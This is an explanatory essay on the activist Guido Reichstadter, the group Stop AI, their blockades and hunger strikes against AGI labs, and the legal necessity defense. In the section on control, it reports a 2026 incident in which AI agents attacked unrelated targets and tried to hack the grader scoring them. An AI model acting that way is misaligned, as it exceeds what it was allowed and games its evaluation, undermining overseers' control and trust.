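# Guido Reichstadter's protests against the race to build AGI

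## Who Guido Reichstadter is and what Stop AI wants

Guido Reichstadter is an activist from Miami who campaigns against the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In 2024 he co-founded Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban AGI permanently. He helped block the doors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and in September 2025 he fasted for 30 days outside the offices of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested him and three others for blocking Anthropic's front doors on November 19, 2026, the day the company's shares first traded.

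### Activism before AI

Reichstadter's protests in 2022 were about the climate and abortion, before he turned to AI. He used to own a jewelry business in Florida, and at 45 he told Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, that he had put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about advanced AI. He told Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, that he began worrying about AI in college and that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made the worry concrete.

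In April of that year, he fasted for 14 days outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County. He wanted her to declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). His fast outside Anthropic three years later was much the same, but it was aimed at a chief executive instead of a mayor.

He first became widely known for a protest in Washington. On June 24, 2022, shortly after the Supreme Court struck down the constitutional right to abortion, he climbed an arch of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge and stayed there for 28 hours. DCist (2022), a Washington news site, reported that he stopped all traffic on the bridge, which carries as many as 77,000 commuters a day. He waved a long green banner, set off green smoke and talked to viewers by livestream, once for almost four hours. His water bottle had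 rolled off the bridge during the climb, so he had nothing to drink.

He also explained on the livestream why he had not simply joined the crowds outside the court. Instead of holding signs for a couple of hours and going home, he wanted people to peacefully occupy the streets of the capital and other big cities, day after day, and bring government and the economy to a halt. "This is what gives you a bargaining position," he said. Even people who seemed to share his view of abortion had mixed reactions, and some complained about the traffic. One supporter outside the courthouse told DCist that her father in Hawaii had joined a street protest for the first time because of Reichstadter.

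Police arrested him when he came down, and he spent the weekend in jail. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia later gave him a suspended 90-day sentence for unlawful entry, a $50 fine and 18 months' probation, according to The Washington Times (2026). During the same round of protests, he chained himself to a security fence and promised to start an organization "dedicated to highly disruptive, outrageous, nonviolent, illegal, civil disobedience and direct action". He was talking about an abortion rights organization, but the description also fits the group he helped to start two years later.

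Direct action means obstructing or exposing something oneself, instead of only asking an authority to stop it. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a public cause by people who accept the legal consequences. The bridge climb was both, but an act can be one without the other. A hunger strike on a public sidewalk need not break any law, and someone who openly refuses to pay a tax commits civil disobedience without obstructing anybody. Reichstadter has been explicit about accepting the consequences. Outside a San Francisco courthouse in November 2025, where he faced charges over the OpenAI protests, he said, "I'm willing to do whatever it nonviolently takes" (Levy, 2025, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*).

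Before his first protest about AI, he had fasted outside an official's door, chained himself to a fence, closed a major road and gone to jail. He still uses such tactics. On May 1, 2026, he climbed the same Washington bridge again, barefoot. He ran out of water on the third day and came down on the sixth. He faces misdemeanor charges of obstruction, unlawful entry and failure to obey an officer. WTOP's *Florida man faces charges after ending multiday protest* lists his stated reasons as AI and the wars in Iran and Palestine. The Washington Times reported a protest against the Iran war and left out AI, which is a real drawback of protesting about three causes at once.

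### AGI, superintelligence and the race to build them

AGI has no agreed test. OpenAI alone has published two definitions, both of which Stop AI (2025) quoted in a July press release. The first is economic and describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The second is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could conceivably meet the first by doing most office jobs well and cheaply, without being smarter than the people it replaced.

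Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in every important respect, presumably including the ability to plan and persuade. Campaigners who talk about human extinction usually have this kind of system in mind. A company could in principle build AGI and stop there, but many campaigners doubt that it would or could, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human direction. If that process works well, superintelligence might follow soon after AGI.

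Some of the demonstrators outside Anthropic in November 2026 called for AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement specifically, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Anthropic's published position is that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

The AGI race is the competition among AI companies, and among states, to build AGI or superintelligence first. Zhou named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as leading contenders in September 2025. In the same interview, Reichstadter spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars and thousands of the world's best engineers, and said he had never seen such a situation in his life. If one company dropped out, the race would not end, since its rivals could continue. Stop AI therefore addresses its main demand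 to governments, though it has held most of its best-known protests at company offices.

### Stop AI and its demands

Reichstadter met his co-founder, Sam Kirchner, through Pause AI, an older and larger protest movement. According to Morgan, he moved to San Francisco in 2024. Zhou puts the move in 2022, which seems less likely because DCist described him as a Miami resident that June and Pause AI did not exist until May 2023. The two men launched Stop AI in 2024. The group's press release lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen, whom most press accounts omit.

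Stop AI has stayed small. In 2026, about 20 members came to a press conference on the steps of San Francisco City Hall on the morning one of them was due to stand trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that attended. *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), its report, describes a group with a meager online presence that has struggled to gain traction in the city.

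The defendant was Wynd Kaufmyn, a former professor and labor organizer at City College of San Francisco and one of the group's lead organizers. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported that she had faced trespassing and related charges alongside Reichstadter and Kirchner. A jury convicted her, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. Kaufmyn met the two founders at a demonstration in support of Palestine. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old who joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic for a day in 2025, had met him at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. Both women were activists long before AI was an issue. Kaufmyn told Morgan that for her the campaign is "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist", and that members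 of the climate group Extinction Rebellion were mentoring Stop AI. The group also has some links to researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke at the City Hall press conference, and Stop AI counts his nonprofit, Evitable, as a loose affiliate.

Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, became interim leader of Stop AI in the fall of 2025, and Kirchner left the group that November. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the group had five coleaders by April 2026.

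Reichstadter co-founded Stop AI, but accounts differ on how he left. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders that year. Either way, the hunger strike outside Anthropic, which began on September 1, was his own project, although Levy listed it among the group's actions. He was involved with the group again by 2026, when Gazetteer SF called him arguably the most radical and best-known activist then affiliated with Stop AI.

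Stop AI wants a permanent, worldwide ban, but its statements differ on what the ban would cover. In its published proposal, the group asks governments to ban "smarter-than-human AI, also known as Artificial General Intelligence", which follows the more demanding of OpenAI's two definitions. Hall told Levy the target was "artificial super intelligence". The July 2025 press release added that all projects working toward AGI, including OpenAI, must shut down.

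Zeta Luiss' *The growing fear of superhuman AI* (2025) quotes a Stop AI manifesto with still broader demands, calling for the destruction of "any existing general-purpose AI model" and a total ban on AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Unlike a ban on building smarter-than-human AI, these measures would take away tools people already use. The press release two months later included neither of them, so it seems safest to treat the ban on smarter-than-human AI as the settled demand and the rest as Stop AI's broadest early demands.

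Stop AI's arguments have also broadened. Early banners and chants were about everyone dying. Hall thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", and under his leadership the group began to talk about more than extinction. Kaufmyn cites autonomous weapons, surveillance, job loss and the resources AI consumes. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that by June 2026 she and her fellow organizers were also shifting their attention from company executives to the city's legislators. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said.

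### A ban or a pause

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. He got the idea for the name from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published that March. The movement asks for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". It wants an international agency, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, to oversee the field, and would allow training where developers could guarantee safety. Bibby, a Pause AI campaigner, told Zeta Luiss that the group does not want to stop small companies from training models, especially in medicine, and that he uses ChatGPT himself for brainstorming and coding.

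Stop AI, by contrast, argues that no experiment could ever show that a system smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever, and concludes that nobody should build one. The disagreement is deep in principle but has little practical effect for now, because both groups want the most advanced training runs to stop. They would disagree over policy only if somebody produced a safety case that Pause AI found convincing.

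They split over method. Pause AI prohibits violence and requires its members to obey the law, which rules out chaining a door. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organization Pause AI US, told Goldman that when Reichstadter and Kirchner pressed for civil disobedience, "I kicked them out". She describes her work as "democratic change through democratic means", such as demonstrations on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She vets volunteers so that the public does not associate the group with extreme views. Stop AI, by contrast, says on its website, "Non-violent resistance is the only answer." The group cites past movements that it says won quickly once enough people cooperated.

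Elmore and Reichstadter both support nonviolence but disagree about whether breaking the law helps. Elmore's caution protects access to lawmakers, which a group with members on trial may find harder to get. Reichstadter has held since the bridge protest in 2022 that lawful protest gives the other side no reason to bargain.

### His AI protests, 2024 to November 2026

- From 2024: Police arrest several Stop AI members over blockades of AI offices and other protests, according to Gazetteer SF; the group's repeated demonstrations at OpenAI include chaining doors shut, as KQED reported.
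- February 22, 2025: Protesters chain OpenAI's front door shut and sit in front of it; Reichstadter later faces charges over the OpenAI protests.
- July 25, 2025: Stop AI calls a two-hour protest outside OpenAI, with Reichstadter as a press contact.
- September 2025: He fasts for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters.
- Early December 2025: Police jail him for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.
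- May 1 to 6, 2026: He occupies the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington over AI and two wars.
- November 19, 2026: Police arrest him at Anthropic's front doors on the day the company goes public.

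## The argument for ending the race by nonviolent lawbreaking

Reichstadter explained his reasons at length in September 2025, in a statement at the start of his fast outside Anthropic and in interviews on the sidewalk there. Put in order, they make an argument with six steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that "exceed human capabilities in every important respect".
2. None of the companies has a "practical roadmap" for controlling such systems.
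3. Their leaders admit that the result could be catastrophic, and they go on anyway.
4. A company has no right to endanger everybody, even if a rival would build the same thing and even if it is more careful than the rival.
5. Time is short, and nobody knows how short.
6. Everyone who understands this should therefore act now, directly and without violence.

He used both quoted phrases when he spoke to Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. The sixth step does not follow from the other five alone, since a person could accept all five and lobby Congress instead of chaining a door.

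### What the companies are building, and how soon

In 2025 the simplest objection was that AGI was far off. In *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, Wilkins cited policy and technology scholars who thought AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came. In their view, companies talked about a race in order to keep investors interested, frighten regulators and win defense contracts. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence and has compared them to a cat, according to To Vima.

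This objection doesn't contradict the first step, because a company can try to build something and fail. But it does count against the fifth step, because there would be no emergency if failure were nearly certain.

It looks weaker after 2026. The main evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, is the length of software tasks that models can finish about half the time, measured by how long the same tasks take people. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. The length has lately doubled about every four months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Its best model made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

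These are Anthropic's figures about its own products, but the company also reported that its models were still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. It acknowledged that more computing power and data might not produce this kind of judgment.

Two of Anthropic's co-founders expect AGI much sooner than the scholars Wilkins cited. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Benjamin Mann has predicted AGI as early as 2027 or 2028, according to Wilkins.

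Both men have a stake in a company that gains when investors believe such predictions, which is what the scholars warned about. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The scholars may still be right that AGI is decades away, but that isn't a safe assumption.

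Reichstadter's argument doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will arrive. He considers the risks unpredictable and potentially catastrophic, according to Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. If nobody knows the date, the time needed to set up a ban matters more. Anthropic pointed out in June that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build. If a worldwide ban took as long, governments would have to begin negotiating well before anyone could be sure that AGI was near. This is a good reason to start early, but it does little to show whether a blockade is the right way to start.

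### Whether anyone can control it

A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is directly relevant to the second step. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He said the agents also sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating their performance.

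Amodei, citing an investigation by the outside evaluator METR, called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The companies do have a safety program, and Reichstadter's claim that they have no "idea" about control goes too far. Amodei is optimistic because he thinks researchers can finally study the problem. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in a sustained way, but today's models are a "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's.

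Anthropic also described an experiment in which AI agents themselves did safety research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

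Some of the people closest to the research have said that, however promising, it has not yet produced a plan. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, acknowledged in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better methods for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

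This was a clear concession of the point Reichstadter had made a year earlier. But neither man said that a plan is impossible, so their remarks are at least as good an argument for a pause until somebody has a plan as for the permanent ban Stop AI wants.

### What Amodei's 25% refers to

Campaigners often cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of disaster. He gave Fortune (2023) an early version that July: "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". By October, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) had quoted him putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" between 10% and 25%.

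Amodei repeated the upper figure in Washington on September 17, 2025, the 17th day of Reichstadter's fast outside Amodei's office. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

These statements cover any catastrophe on the scale of civilization, which could include a collapse or a lasting loss of control that people survived, so they are not estimates of human extinction. They also give no date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. It is therefore wrong to say he gives AI a 25% chance of killing everyone. Hubinger's estimate is a better one to cite for extinction, since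 he put the odds of it happening within the next decade above 10%.

The third step of Reichstadter's argument concerns what the leaders believe, so their estimates of the risk can support it even if they are only honest guesses. LeCun thinks all such numbers are guesses and considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Inside a laboratory, "10%" may express little more than great uncertainty about something new. Axios compared such estimates to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe.

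The admission may not prove that the companies should stop. Surgeons also perform operations that carry a 10% risk of death, but they do so with the patient's consent and because they think the patient would be worse off without the operation. Nobody has asked the public for its consent to AGI, so the companies' defense rests on the claim that the public would be worse off without it.

### Anthropic's case for staying in the race

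Amodei argues that other people will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, and that the outcome depends on who builds it and how. In his September 2026 essay he wrote that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also argues that a careful company at the front can get the others to follow its example, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies usually take an interest in the practice.

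He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic set out narrower conditions for a slowdown in its June 2026 text. It wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced development. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) had a headline about Anthropic urging a global pause, which is rather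 stronger than what the company wrote.

Since then Anthropic has taken some small steps alone. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

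Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about Amodei's September proposal. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and the proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the details, he decided that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

The broader criticism is that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published the day before the company's shares began trading, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused its executives of wearing "two faces". He said they warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that recursive self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". The institute also said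 that Anthropic had abandoned promises to pause unsafe development earlier in 2026. If so, its assurance that it would stop is less reliable than it seems, because the company alone decides when the condition for stopping is met and has already relaxed an earlier commitment.

Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, is a more sympathetic critic. He believes Amodei has real convictions, and he doesn't completely rule out that Anthropic's strategy could work. As he understands it from some employees, the plan is to build the most capable AI the company can still align, stop there, and use it to improve the world's position. He thinks Anthropic greatly underestimates how hard alignment is and overestimates its ability to identify that limit and stop at it. Startup founders are usually too optimistic about their plans, and this normally does little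 harm, but he thinks a mistake of that size would be unacceptable here.

### Whether the race would end if one company stopped

A pause by one company would almost certainly not end the race, since the others could carry on. Anthropic argues that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. The Council on Foreign Relations called the alternative, a verified pause in several countries, an extremely complex process of arms control.

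Restraint by one laboratory might still slow the race. Raemon's impression is that OpenAI would be less committed to recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less committed to it. Willison (2026) reposted a suggestion by Jeremy Howard, an AI developer, that the laboratory with the best model should let everyone else use it but not use it for its own frontier research. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. This doesn't seem to follow, since a rival with access to the best model could presumably build a better one.

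Amodei's position also contains some tension. If a leading company's example can change how its competitors behave, its decision to stop should have some influence on them too. He could answer that the influence comes from staying in the lead, and that a company that stops soon loses its lead. But he also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation and objects to letting the industry, especially a company that is currently winning, set its own pace.

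For Reichstadter the answer doesn't settle much, because his complaint is about rights. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," he told Wilkins. On this view, a person may not play Russian roulette with a stranger just because someone else is waiting to do it with two bullets. Anthropic's view is closer to the surgeon's, in which the right choice is the one that leaves people safest overall. The rights argument is hard to answer if Anthropic adds to the danger, but if its presence lowers the risk to everybody, the people Reichstadter speaks for might prefer that it stay. Neither side can show whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk.

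His demand was also wider than the objection suggests, because he wanted Anthropic both to stop and to do everything in its power to end the whole race. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, asked for much the same in November 2026. He wanted Anthropic to drop recursive self-improvement immediately and push for binding laws that make its competitors do the same.

### Why he insists on nonviolence

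"We are in an emergency," Reichstadter wrote at the start of the fast. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." He asks the same of everyone who shares his beliefs. On the 16th day, an interviewer asked him why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on extinction risk, was not on hunger strike too. Reichstadter replied that people can find many reasons not to do things.

Amodei warned against this sort of urgency in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", and that this made a backlash inevitable. Eight months later he was calling for a slowdown himself, so the evidence has at least moved in Reichstadter's direction. It doesn't follow that breaking the law is the right response. Reichstadter also argues that disruption gives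 ordinary people bargaining power that lawful protest doesn't, and he claims a right of necessity to justify his blockades.

His model for disruption is the civil rights movement. In the same interview he said that police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren during the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, and that the arrests changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. "Directly" is an overstatement, since the act passed the following year after much other work. But the example explains why he rules out violence. The public sympathized with the children because they were plainly doing no harm, and a campaign that injured people would lose that sympathy.

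Reichstadter's own argument is also a reason for him to avoid violence. He accuses the companies of endangering people who never agreed to the risk, and an attack on a laboratory would endanger its staff and neighbors in the same way.

### Kirchner's break with Stop AI

In November 2025, Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, allegedly broke the group's commitment to nonviolence. Morgan reports that Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting, apparently frustrated that the group was softening its message about extinction. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. When the others refused, he allegedly struck Matthew Hall, the new leader, several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

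Kirchner apologized afterward, but Stop AI expelled him. He then disappeared and missed a court date. A member called the police to warn that he could be a danger to employees of AI laboratories, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Members said they knew of no specific threat. Stop AI described the events on X and reaffirmed its commitment to nonviolence. Kirchner was still missing when Morgan's article appeared in February 2026. Morgan writes that Reichstadter had left the group the previous August, and she does not connect him with the incident.

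Stop AI acted quickly, even though calling the police on a founder was bound to bring damaging news coverage. It spent the following months working on its internal culture. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, begged other campaigners to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn, who had tried to help Kirchner, believes anxiety about an impending catastrophe led to his disappearance.

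Goldman's April 2026 Fortune article on Pause AI and Stop AI followed an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By then Stop AI had five coleaders, and Elmore was vetting Pause AI US's volunteers for extreme views. Neither the article's timing nor a remark that Kirchner reportedly made five months before the attack is evidence that either group was involved in it.

### Whether belief in extinction strains nonviolence

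The argument could probably be used to justify violence too. If everyone is about to die, almost any harm to a few people can look small, and insisting on nonviolence can start to seem hard to justify. Reichstadter's own language comes close to this reasoning. He has said that he couldn't live with himself if he didn't do "everything in my power", and he urged people through Wilkins to lock the companies' doors shut. But he ruled out violence outside the courthouse that November, when he said he would do whatever it "nonviolently" takes.

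The comparison of harms is a bad argument for violence even if his premises are right. It assumes that violence would prevent the catastrophe, but an attack on one company, like one company's withdrawal, would leave the others in the race. It would also probably turn the public and the government against the campaign. The argument also requires more confidence about the future than the forecasts support, because a protester who is wrong about the date can end a fast or unchain a door but can't undo a killing.

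One case can't show how often such beliefs lead to violence. Kirchner and Reichstadter had much the same fear of extinction, and two months before Kirchner's alleged assault, Reichstadter was holding a hunger strike on a sidewalk. People under great stress may also break with a group for reasons largely unrelated to its doctrine. Even so, a movement that tells its members they may have only a few years to live should expect some of them to take it literally, and Stop AI seems to have learned this. At its last public event of 2025, a vigil outside City Hall, its members also prayed for AI company employees, and one called the employees' lives "sacred and important too".

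## Blocking OpenAI's doors and the necessity defense

Reichstadter told KQED that he and other Stop AI members blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February", meaning October 2024 to February 2025. The last of these blockades, on February 22, 2025, is the best documented because a jury eventually heard about it.

The record of the earlier protests is less clear. KQED reported that members were already facing charges over protests in 2024 when they returned in February 2025. Levy wrote that three members chained themselves to the doors in 2024 to keep employees from getting to work, and that their arrests led to the criminal case. The 2026 trial concerned events on February 22, 2025, so either Levy had the year wrong or prosecutors had narrowed the case by then. Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn became co-defendants.

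### February 22, 2025

The group met at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street, near the Chase Center arena. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors, and invited anyone who agreed to join. Reichstadter then said in a short speech that OpenAI was a threat to everyone and not a legitimate business, and that people may protect their own lives and the people they love. "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action," he said. He put a steel chain through the handles of the front door, locked it, and sat down in front of it with the others.

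OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused. Police detained several people, including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, and cut the chain off the door.

The sidewalk offer later helped the prosecution, because it showed that the police didn't object to the protest itself. But Reichstadter could hardly have accepted it, since he wanted to obstruct the company and people standing on the sidewalk wouldn't have done that.

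### What the blockade stopped

February 22 was a Saturday, and KQED reported that OpenAI's offices were closed. KQED also wrote that the three defendants "readily admit they prevented business operations", but they can't have prevented much. A few employees may have wanted to get in, but most would have been at home anyway. Chaining an office door also doesn't affect the computers that train OpenAI's models, which are in data centers elsewhere.

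At least one of the blockades was more than a gesture, since Levy describes members at the earlier protest trying to keep people from their jobs. But there is no good evidence that any blockade delayed OpenAI's research, even by a day. Kirchner had said through the bullhorn that the group would try to prevent the company from building AGI, and the February blockade failed to do that.

Reichstadter judged the blockades differently when he spoke to KQED that fall. He said they had "gotten attention around the world" and had led to a subpoena for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This claim is more plausible, but it is about publicity and fits badly with what he said before he locked the door, when he spoke of a right to stop an imminent threat.

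### The Altman subpoena and Reichstadter's time in jail

In November 2025 a member of the defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was onstage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco with Steve Kerr, the head coach of the Golden State Warriors. The defendants wanted Altman to testify at their trial about the dangers of AI. The incident made national headlines. Altman had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", and Kaufmyn cited that remark as one of her reasons for the blockade.

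Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge and issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had missed the hearing. A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF. Kaufmyn said months later that her lawyers hoped to reissue it.

By then Reichstadter was under a stay-away order, which barred him from OpenAI's premises while his case was pending. On Wednesday, December 3, he announced on X that he would keep protesting there anyway. Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day, and jail records showed that he was still in San Francisco County Jail on Friday, held without bond. His trial had been due to start that Friday, but the court moved it to January 29.

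Kaufmyn stood trial first, later in 2026. Press coverage of her case does not report how Reichstadter's charges ended or how long he stayed in jail. He was free by May 1, 2026, when he climbed the bridge in Washington, and he spoke at the press conference on the day Kaufmyn was due in court.

### A moral right and a legal defense

The "right of necessity" that Reichstadter invoked at OpenAI's door was a moral claim that people in mortal danger may break a minor law to save themselves, whatever a court later decides. Someone can believe this and still expect a conviction, as people who commit civil disobedience usually do.

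A defendant who uses the necessity defense asks for an acquittal, admitting the act but arguing that it wasn't a crime in the circumstances. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard.

Although the defendants said they accepted the legal consequences, they wanted a jury to acquit them. They explained that they wanted the trial itself. Stop AI said it would be the first time "a jury of normal people" had to consider the threat of extinction. The defendants needed the necessity defense to put that threat before the jury. Without it, jurors would mostly have to decide whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a locked door and refused to move, which she didn't dispute. She guessed that the trial would take ten days if the judge allowed the defense, and less if not.

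California judges explain the defense to juries with a standard instruction, CALCRIM 3403. The defendant must prove that:

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
4. she actually believed the acts were necessary to prevent the harm;
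5. a reasonable person would have believed so too in the same circumstances;
6. she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. For the necessity defense, the defendant has the burden of proof but faces a lower standard. She has to show that each of the six elements is more likely true than not. A judge can also keep the defense from the jury if there isn't substantial evidence for every element.

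### How the blockade fares under the test

The necessity defense requires an emergency, which California courts take to mean an imminent danger. Kaufmyn told KQED that the group believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". That is a long time for a defense that deals with dangers like blizzards and fires. Reichstadter thinks nobody knows how close the danger is, which is a good argument for caution but makes imminence harder to prove.

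The best reply is that the harm and the last chance to prevent it may come at different times. If companies could soon build a system that nobody can switch off, the emergency would be now, even if the deaths came years later. Reichstadter suggested this on X before his December arrest, writing that no one knows which day will be the last chance to act. A court could accept this logic and still ask why the last chance was likely to come in February 2025. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026 would be much better evidence of danger than anything available then, but it came too late to help his defense, because the test is what a reasonable person would have believed at the time of the act.

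The defense is probably weakest on legal alternatives. The police pointed out one on the spot, a few feet away. Another was to persuade lawmakers, whom the advocacy group ControlAI briefs. Its US executive director, Connor Leahy, has testified to Congress. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, he said that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these risks and are often very concerned once they do. If so, ordinary persuasion had barely begun, let alone failed. Lawsuits are another possibility. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to freeze the development of the most advanced AI (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*).

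The defendants could argue that letters and lawsuits are not "adequate" alternatives because they take years and the companies won't wait. But this argument works only if the illegal act is more effective than the legal ones, and a locked door on a Saturday was no more effective.

The defendants had a stronger case on proportion. Nobody was hurt, and a few hours' inconvenience is trivial next to a risk of extinction. The main objection is that a chained exit is dangerous in a fire if anyone is inside, but the danger was small because the offices were closed and people were sitting right by the lock.

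Kaufmyn's sincerity was not seriously in doubt. It is harder to say whether her belief was reasonable, because the instruction concerns a specific belief, that *the act was necessary to prevent the harm*. Eminent scientists could help her show that fear of AI is reasonable. Stop AI members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who has put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 20%. Altman's testimony would have helped in the same way. But a juror could agree with Hinton and still doubt that chaining a door would lower the risk.

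The last element, that the defendant did not help cause the emergency, gave her no trouble.

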